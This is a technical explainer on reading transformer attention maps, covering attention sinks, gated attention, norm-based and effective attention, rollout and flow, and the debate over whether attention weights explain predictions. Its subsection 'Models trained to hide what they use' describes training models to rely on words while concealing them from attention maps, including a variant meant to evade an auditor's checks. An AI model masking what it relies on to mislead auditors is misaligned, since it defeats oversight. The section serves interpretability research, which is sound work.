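|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| With sink logit | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

A sink logit doesn't change the ratios between the other tokens' attention weights. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding one is equivalent to multiplying an ordinary softmax row by a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.39. Rescaling the row to sum to 1 would hide that number, just as deleting the BOS column hides the sink's share of attention.

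Whether a saved map includes the sink logit's share depends on the software, but you can check by adding up the weights in a few rows. If each row sums to less than 1, the missing part went to the sink logit. If each sums to 1, the software either rescaled the weights or kept the sink logit as an extra column, and you can tell which by counting the columns.

The first token can still be a sink in these models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found BOS sinks in gpt-oss-20b, especially in its middle layers. Their strength rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because some layers can attend only to nearby tokens, which often don't include BOS. In the example above, 0.61 of the row goes to the sink logit and 0.23 to BOS, so a sink share based on BOS alone would be far too low.

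Fu and colleagues found that gpt-oss, unlike Llama, keeps its first-token sink when the whole input is one repeated token. If every token has the same score as the sink logit, the formula gives token weights that sum to 1/2 in the first row, 2/3 in the second and 3/4 in the third. The head's output therefore grows with position, so the model can tell the copies apart, which may explain why the sink remains.

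Gated attention scales a head's output after the softmax. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, uses this kind of gate in a quarter of its layers, while the others use linear attention, which doesn't produce a softmax map. Each row of a gated head's map still sums to 1, but the map doesn't show the gate's value. If "cat" has a weight of 0.60 and the gate is 0.02, its effective weight is 0.012. Developers should save the gate values along with the map. If the gate has a separate value for each channel, no single number can correct the row, and the length of the gated output is a better guide.

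Gating also makes sinks rarer than a sink logit does. *Softpick* (2025) reports that 48% of heads had an average first-token weight above 0.2 with an ordinary softmax, 19% with a sink logit like the one in gpt-oss, and 5% with gated attention. A gated model's map may therefore look more informative because it has no bright first column, even when the gate has switched the head off.

The sinks that remain in a gated model may also be of a different kind. When *A Unifying View* trained an image model with gating, sinks with short value vectors disappeared, while sinks that add a shared vector at every position rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A developer who dismissed every bright column as unused attention would be wrong more often in that model than in the version without gates.

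## What the weights leave out

An attention sink can receive most of the weight in a row of the attention map and still add almost nothing to the head's output if its value vector is short. The same can happen at any position, because each position's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector.

### Contributions and cancellation

After the output projection, a head's output at query position $i$ is a sum with one term per key position:

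$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the state the head reads at position $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector, and $W_O$ is the head's slice of the output projection. The transformed value is $f(x_j)$, and the position's contribution is $A_{ij} f(x_j)$. The contribution's length is the attention weight times the length of the transformed value, as in this invented row.

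| Position | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

Position 1 has more than five times the weight of position 2 but contributes less than a seventh as much. Even position 3, which would look almost black on a heat map, contributes more than position 1.

Contributions can also cancel, which their lengths don't show. Suppose three positions contribute (0.60, 0), (−0.60, 0) and (0, 0.10). The first two cancel, so the output is (0, 0.10), the shortest of the three contributions. The first two still matter in one sense, since removing either would leave the other's 0.60 in the output. One check for cancellation is to divide the length of the output by the sum of the contribution lengths. Here that is 0.10 divided by 1.30, or about 0.08, while a value near 1 would mean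 that the contributions mostly point the same way. *Contribution Weights* reports some of this opposition in real heads, between the sink and the other tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What changed in the reading of BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which replaces each weight with the norm, or length, of the vector its token contributes. They applied it to BERT-base on the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, and found the same large weights on [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, but the contributions from these tokens were generally small.

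For [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed value vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to the input.

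The correction also affects ordinary words. Rarer words had longer transformed value vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between vector length and frequency rank, while the attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). A common word and a rare name can therefore look equally bright on the map even though the name contributes more.

### Adding the rest of the layer

A head's output is only part of what leaves the attention block, because the block adds it to the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of the result at each position comes from other positions. They added up the contributions from all other positions to get one vector, $c$, and everything from the position itself, including the residual stream, to get another, $p$. The mixing ratio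 is

$$r = \frac{\lVert c \rVert}{\lVert c \rVert + \lVert p \rVert}$$

The ratio compares lengths measured after the vectors are added, so contributions that cancel don't inflate it. In BERT-base, the average ratio depended heavily on what the calculation included.

| What the calculation includes | Average mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and transformed values | 85.2% |
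| Weights, with the residual stream assumed to count equally | 48.6% |
| Weights, transformed values and the actual residual stream | 22.3% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% |

(The rows that use only weights add up shares instead of vectors.) BERT normalises after adding the block's output. This step divides the whole vector by its standard deviation. Once that number is known, each contribution can be divided by it separately, so the calculation is exact.

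Most of the representation at a position was already there before attention, although the attention map makes nearly all of it appear to come from other positions. A low mixing ratio doesn't show that the attention was unimportant, because a small change can still be decisive if a later layer uses the direction that changed.

The feed-forward block is harder to include because applying its activation function to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, and two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to its input. Together they produce 1, but processed separately they produce 2 and 0, which add up to 2. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients to divide the output among the inputs. This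 method raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and credits each one with the change it causes along the way. Here the credits are 2 and −1, which add up to the correct output of 1. If the inputs were 2 and −3, the output and both credits would be 0, because the block would erase both tokens' contributions.

In BERT and GPT-2, the feed-forward step changed which cells of the map had the largest values, strongly so in some layers. It often strengthened links between pieces of a word or between words in a fixed expression, which fits its role in detokenisation. The residual connection and normalisation around it then partly undid these changes.

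Kobayashi and colleagues included two causal language models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. Both are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not hold for larger models, but the basic correction is still easy to apply. In a Llama-style model, it requires only the attention weights, the value vectors and each head's slice of the output projection. Each head has its own slice even when several heads share value vectors.

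Some systems use a simpler measure that multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. This leaves out the output projection, which can lengthen one value vector and shorten another. Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, used this measure to drop the lowest-scoring input tokens and speed up a T5-based model that answers questions from 100 retrieved passages. Their system cut generation time by up to 62.2% with at most a 2% loss in performance, but it also skipped layers, so that figure doesn't isolate the benefit of weighting by value.

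### Different weights, same output

Suppose the transformed values of three tokens lie along one line, so that we can describe them with the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Two quite different rows of attention weights can then give the same result.

| Attention weights | Contributions | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0 |

The first row puts the most weight on the middle token and the second does the opposite, but the rest of the model receives the same vector either way. Multiplying the weights by the values doesn't show which token mattered more, because the weighted values also differ between the two rows.

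Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens in any head when the sequence is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let $T$ be the matrix with the $n$ transformed values as its rows. Each row comes from a value vector with $d_{\text{head}}$ entries, so at most $d_{\text{head}}$ rows can be independent of one another. If $n$ is larger than $d_{\text{head}}$, there are nonzero vectors $z$ with $zT = 0$, and adding one to a row of weights $a$ changes nothing:

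$$(a + z)\,T = aT$$

The new weights must also sum to 1 and can't be negative. The first condition uses up one more dimension, so the proof requires $n > d_{\text{head}} + 1$. The second can always be met, because the softmax gives every visible position a positive weight, and adding a small enough multiple of $z$ keeps them all positive. How far the weights can move depends on the row. If one position has nearly all the weight, the other weights can't decrease much before reaching zero, so the alternatives may all look much like the original.

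With a causal mask, $n$ is the number of positions the row can attend to. In a head with 128 dimensions, the argument applies from row 130 onwards. The weights in the last row of a 1,000-token prompt could change in at least 871 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

The proof means that two visibly different rows of weights may produce the same output. It doesn't mean that the model could have produced the other weights, because the proof holds the values fixed and changes the weights by hand, whereas the model computes its weights from queries and keys.

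Brunner and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting the part of each row that has no effect and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective attention matches the ordinary weights for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens and correlates with them less and less as sequences get longer. The peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with the norm-based result. In the example above, both rows become (0, 0.2, 0.4). These values sum to 0.6, so they aren't shares, and other rows can have negative values.

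Naim and Asher (2024) object in *On explaining with attention matrices* that such numbers are hard to interpret as an explanation. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights. It turns both rows of the example into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whereas effective attention gives the last token twice as much weight as the middle one. The corrected map therefore depends on which definition a developer picks.

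Efficient attention can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that it never is. With the same values of 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become approximately (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which still sum to 1 and give the same output of 0.03. In their experiments, replacing the original weights with efficient attention left predictions almost unchanged, but the models were text classifiers with a single attention layer, not transformers. For debugging, comparing a head's output vectors in two runs avoids having to choose between definitions of attention.

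### What a position holds after several layers

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much BERT's hidden states mix information from different positions by calculating how sensitive each state is to each input token. After the first layer, the input token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of a state's total sensitivity. The median fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12.

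The original token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and a simple linear map could recover 93% of the input tokens from the final hidden states. A hidden state can therefore be easy to match to its input token even if it depends mostly on other tokens.

These results seem to conflict with the mixing ratio of 18.8% per attention block. This is probably partly because the sensitivity measure adds up the lengths of the tokens' contributions, while the mixing ratio uses the length of their sum. If 50 tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.02 in unrelated directions, the lengths add up to 1.0, but the sum of the vectors has a length of about 0.14. Mixing also compounds over layers. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of what was there before, about 8% of the original would remain.

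Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." and a head in layer 20 attends to the full stop. The head may be idle, or it may be collecting a summary of the sentence that earlier layers stored there. The column label is the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace attention through all the layers back to the input tokens. Both average the heads in each layer, then account for the residual stream by replacing each averaged map $A$ with $0.5A + 0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

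In an example with three tokens and two layers, position 2 in layer 1 gives 0.8 of its weight to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 3 gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to tokens 1, 2 and 3. In layer 2, position 3 gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to tokens 1, 2 and 3. After the residual adjustment, these weights become 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65.

Rollout multiplies the adjusted weights along each path and adds up the paths. Information from token 1 can reach the last position through position 1, 2 or 3, so its score is

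$$0.05 \times 1.00 + 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.235$$

Attention flow treats the same attention weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 1 gets $0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.45$. In deeper networks, paths share pipes, and an algorithm has to find the largest total the pipes can carry.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
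| Attention weights in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rollout | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.520 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The layer 2 map makes token 2 look six times as important as token 1. Rollout gives them almost equal scores, because much of the information at position 2 came from token 1. Flow gives token 1 the higher score. It computes each token's score separately, so the scores don't sum to 1.

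To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model without a causal mask to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one token at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model adapted to classify sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients instead. The correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, so the improvement on the small model is weak evidence that the methods would help on much larger ones.

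Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias both rollout and flow towards early tokens. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout, when adapted to models that generate text from images and text, produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, perhaps because of the mask. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. Flow was too slow to test because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

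Both methods also share most of the gaps in the attention maps they combine. They ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and they have no negative weights, so contributions from different tokens can't cancel. They also weight attention and the residual stream equally, which implies a mixing ratio of 48.6% in BERT-base, far above the measured 18.8%.

Attention sinks make this worse. If every position puts 80% of its attention on BOS in every layer, rollout moves 40% of the remaining credit to BOS at each layer. After 12 layers, BOS has 99.8% of the credit, even if its value vectors are close to zero.

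*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also produces the same map of an image whichever class the model favours. Rollout therefore can't explain why a model chose one answer over another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) appropriately uses "information flow" only for what the multiplied maps encode, not for how the hidden states change.

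A rollout can use norm-based maps instead of the raw attention weights. This accounts for the values and the residual stream, but it still discards the vectors' directions because the maps record only their lengths in each layer.

### Why a head attends where it does

None of these corrections explains why a position received its weight. To look for the reason in the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues broke the scores down into features, which are directions in the hidden state that represent recognisable properties.

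Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the model's weight matrices instead. Their method writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one direction in the hidden state and produces one output vector. It searches for parts such that only a few are necessary on any given input, and removing any combination of the others hardly affects the model's output. The score between query position $i$ and key position $j$ then becomes a sum over pairs of parts:

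$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} q_c(i)\; m_{cc'}(i-j)\; k_{c'}(j)$$

Here $q_c(i)$ is how strongly query part $c$ responds at position $i$, $k_{c'}(j)$ is how strongly key part $c'$ responds at position $j$, and $m_{cc'}$ is how well the two match at that distance. (The formula leaves out the usual scaling.)

The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts in one attention layer. Three pairs show how different the reasons behind a bright cell can be:

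- A query part and a key part that are both active on nearly every token match best at short distances, which produces attention to the previous token.
- The same query part matches another key part at longer distances. That key part responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and newlines, so the pair draws attention back to the last boundary in the text.
- A query part that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches a key part that responds to "it", which picks out phrases like "it is".

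Removing the query part in the first pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect on this attention. Several heads therefore shared the behaviour, although one of them looked like a typical previous-token head. That head gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token and also took part in the search for boundaries.

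A label such as "previous-token head" can hide the head's other functions and the other heads that do the same thing. If "it" comes just before "is", the cell could be bright because of the distance between the two tokens, the phrase "it is", or both, and only breaking down the attention score can separate these causes. So far, the evidence for this method on attention comes from a very small model, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't fully work out what the model does with the information it collects from text boundaries.

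## Whether high attention weight means causal influence

Even an attention map corrected for sinks and value vectors shows only what a head passes on, not whether this changes the model's output. Researchers began debating the link between attention and output in 2019, using models much simpler than today's transformers.

### Three tests of attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

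Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer made the prediction from that average.

The first test compared the attention weights with two measures of each word's importance. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a word while the attention weights stay fixed, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The table reports agreement as Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where the table gives a range, the endpoints are the values for the two classes.

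| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | No recurrence, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs. The last column is for a simpler model in which each state depends only on its own word. Its higher values suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network. A BiLSTM's state at one word also contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on the state isn't a weight on that word alone.

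Unimportant words in a long text could also add noise to the rankings and lower τ. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, which are affected by the same noise, generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. They couldn't rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

The second test shuffled the attention weights 100 times while leaving the hidden states unchanged. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

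The third test searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the model's classification output by no more than 0.01. The measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. The search often found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

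The main exception was records that the model classified as showing diabetes. Moving attention to other words often changed these predictions, probably because a few words carried nearly all the evidence.

### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that the attention layer reads, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

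Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended item usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84–90% of cases. In only about 8–12% of cases, removing the top sentence changed the class and removing the random one didn't. They suggest that a question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so removing one may not change the prediction.

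If the top item has a weight of 0.6, removing it and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 multiplies every other weight by 2.5. The test therefore shows whether the rest of the text can support the decision on its own, not whether the top item contributed to it.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose states mixed information from several words or sentences, the gradient ranking took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In some recurrent models, the predicted class did not change until a large share of a text's words had been removed.

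In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better than it. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simpler model.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation test convincing but objected to the other two tests. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, after training, and no trained model had produced them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weighted states to a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same number. This is related to the identifiability problem in the previous section.

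Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by training models that spread it evenly. On AG News, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On 20 Newsgroups it fell from 0.942 to 0.934, and on the diabetes task from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped both news datasets as unsuitable for settling the question. The lowest correlations in the table above therefore come from a task on which attention makes almost no difference.

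Next, they trained the same model with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary between runs. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights stayed similar. On records without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, so it is less impressive that a search can find very different weights for those records.

They also trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, the training loss was

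$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the new model $a$ and the original model $b$. The second rewards distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method had to use a single set of parameters for every text. The resulting weights were less extreme but still differed substantially from the originals, with little or no loss of accuracy.

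| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| F1 of the adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Divergence between their weights (maximum 0.69) | 0.409 | 0.481 | 0.514 | 0.405 |

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and made it average the words using frozen weights from another source. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

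| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped more than those the simple network learned for itself, so they contain real information about which words matter for the task. This is good evidence against calling them arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. (Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result to skewed data and to an adversary that stayed closer to the original.)

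The IMDb adversary in this table had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model. It did use the weights shown on its map, but they highlighted such unhelpful words that the simple network did better with evenly spread attention than with these weights. A developer couldn't tell from the adversary's accuracy that its map is a poor guide to which words are helpful. Ordinary training neither rewards nor penalises such maps.

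Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on what an explanation is for. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its prediction. Given their results, attention is still useful for plausible explanations, but anyone who wants a single faithful one has reason to worry. Debugging needs a faithful explanation, because a merely plausible one can lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

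### Why the results carry over only partly

Bastings and Filippova point out that the dispute was mostly about BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, and that the findings may not hold for tasks where attention is crucial. They cite evidence that a translation model performs much worse when its attention is spread evenly, while random attention weights hardly affect text classifiers.

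*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) fits this pattern. It tried to train adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method didn't produce different weights for these tasks. This suggests that a model has less freedom to attend elsewhere when it has to find a particular piece of text, although one method's failure doesn't prove that no alternative weights exist.

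Even if a model needs attention, its attention weights are not necessarily the best explanation of its output. Researchers first used attention maps in translation, to match words with their translations, but Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which gradient-type methods did this better.

Transformers also have the problem of mixed hidden states, because every layer after the first takes as input states that attention has already mixed. Most attention maps in a large model are therefore closer to the BiLSTM case than to the simpler model in which attention did well.

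The numbers from the 2019 classifiers apply less well to LLaMA-3.2-1B. In those classifiers, the attention layer's output went almost directly to the prediction, so each weight had one short route to the output. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the output of a head in layer 3 can pass through heads and feed-forward blocks in all the later layers. Shuffling one head's attention weights would change one of the 512 maps and the input to everything after it. Serrano and Smith didn't test multi-head attention, and they warn that a change in the predicted class is too crude a measure for language models, where almost anything might change the next token.

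### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - w)$$

Here $w$ is the total attention weight on the words to be hidden. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 if these words get half the attention and 0.01 if they get 1%. The results below are for a BiLSTM with $\lambda = 0.1$.

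| Task and hidden words | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy, weight | With penalty: accuracy, weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon; gender words | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Gender of a biography's subject; gender words | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, almost 0 |
| Sentiment of a review with an unrelated sentence added; the review | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |

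The second row is the clearest case because the labels in that dataset depend only on gender pronouns. A model with perfect accuracy must use them, even though its attention map suggests that it ignores them. In the first row, the hidden words add only about three percentage points of accuracy. Hiding words from the map can also make a model less accurate, as in the third row, where accuracy fell by 16 points.

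One way the models do this is to move information from a hidden word into the states of its neighbours and attend to those. But even without this mixing, a model that attended directly to separate word embeddings still reached 99.4% on the gender task after the weight on the hidden words had fallen from 99.2% to 3.4%. Pruthi and colleagues found that when information can't move between words, models tend to lengthen the hidden words' vectors to make up for the low weights. Other workarounds varied with the random seed.

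In a user study, the altered maps led participants to believe that a gender-biased occupation classifier didn't use gender. Pruthi and colleagues also adapted the method to BERT, including a version that penalises the largest weight in any head, in case an auditor checks heads one by one.

Few developers will debug a model that someone trained to mislead them, but the experiments show that a model can use a word that gets almost no attention. They also give teams a reason to be cautious about training attention to match human highlights, because such training can change the map more than it changes what the model uses.

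### Weight and effect in recent models

Newer studies have compared attention weights with causal effects inside transformers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, discussed earlier, reports that in the tabulated head, position 11 had more than ten times the attention weight of position 31 but less than a third of its patching effect. Three non-prime positions (9, 25 and 26) were among the ten with the largest effects, although they received negligible attention.

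The effect comes from replacing the whole hidden state at a position, so it includes every route from that position to the output, while the weight in the table is for one head. Other heads may account for part of the gap. But positions 11 and 13 also received the most attention across all layers, so the choice of head is unlikely to explain all of it.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared whole heads in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from labelled example rows. The version they tested has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend between columns. In one task, the model had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ from the columns $a$, $b$ and $c$.

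Two heads in the first layer were equally focused, each with a normalised entropy of 0.22, on a scale where 1 means evenly spread attention. Removing one had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as large as for any head outside that layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. A developer who picked heads by how sharp their maps look would have had no reason to prefer one over the other. The study covers only two synthetic tasks, but the same contrast appeared in the first layer on both.

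In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) found a similar gap in a model that attends over layers. The design, called block attention residuals, gives each attention or feed-forward block a softmax-weighted mixture of earlier stages, instead of adding every block's output to the residual stream at full strength. These weights look as though they show which stages the model relies on.

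Javadov tested whether high attention weight means causal influence on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. He blocked one group of stages at a time, rescaled the other weights and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

| Source | Weight, attention blocks | Fall when blocked | Weight, feed-forward blocks | Fall when blocked |
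|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed stage | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older stages | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current stage | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward blocks, the current stage had more than twice the weight of the embeddings but only a fifth of their effect. Averaging the weights over all layers may partly explain this, because nearly all of the embeddings' effect came from the first third of the layers.

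As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary model into the same design, with weights set by a fixed formula. These weights gave an average of 0.84 to the current stage whatever the input. Blocking that stage also did the most damage, so the stage with the most weight had the largest effect even though the model had not learned these weights. The trained model answered only 54% of the questions correctly (guessing would give 25%), and the study covers one model of each kind, so the exact figures matter less than the mismatch.

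### What happens after the head

A head can attend strongly to a token and pass on a large vector without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use that vector. Each later block reads only certain directions in the residual stream, and information outside those directions has no effect on that block.

One head may also cancel another's effect. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "Kampala" and another subtracts 3. Their net effect on that logit is zero, although each map may have a bright cell at "Uganda". Removing the first head lowers the logit by 3 if the second works independently. But if the second depends on the first head's output, it may stop subtracting, leaving the logit unchanged.

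Duplication makes a component look unimportant even when the model uses it. Suppose two heads copy the same fact to the last position, and a later feed-forward block responds fully if at least one copy arrives. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both loses the fact. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of testing components one at a time. It cites a 2019 study that removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed very little.

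The text can also repeat information. If two retrieved documents name the capital of Uganda, removing just one may leave the answer unchanged. The developer could wrongly conclude that the model answered from memory.

Finally, later parts of the network can compensate for a head's loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When a developer removes it, a later head that had been attending mostly to BOS shifts to the relevant passage and adds 2.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, a sixth of what the first head originally contributed. Kamath and colleagues suspected something similar in the "Aunt Sally" example.

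Normalisation can produce a similar effect without any head changing its behaviour. Suppose the final hidden state is (6, 8), where the first number supports the right answer, and one head contributed (2, 4) of it. Scaling the state to length 1 gives the answer a value of 0.60. Without the head, the state is (4, 4), and the scaled value is 0.71. Removing the head raises the answer's value even though the head added evidence for the right answer, because it added even more to the second number.

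A small effect from removing a head therefore shows that the model can manage without it on that input, not that the head did nothing in the original run. TabPFN may be an example. Gupta and colleagues copied the output of one layer 13 head from a normal run into a corrupted one, which restored the prediction by 0.228 standard deviations. This matched the best result for the first-layer head whose removal mattered most, but removing the layer 13 head had an effect of only 0.015. Spare capacity elsewhere in the network would explain the difference, although the two measurements start from different runs and aren't directly comparable.

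### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights can still predict influence well if one knows which heads to read. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) proposes AT2, which uses experiments to learn which heads to read. It estimates how much each source, such as a sentence in a retrieved document, influenced a generated passage.

For each head, AT2 adds up the attention weights on the source's tokens and averages the sum over the generated tokens. It then combines the heads:

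$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

Here $a_h(s)$ is head $h$'s attention to source $s$, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient for how much to rely on that head. The following invented example has two heads and two documents.

| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| With coefficients of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B | 0.275 | 0.135 |

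The plain average favours document 2. If earlier experiments have shown that head A is a much better guide to influence, the ranking reverses.

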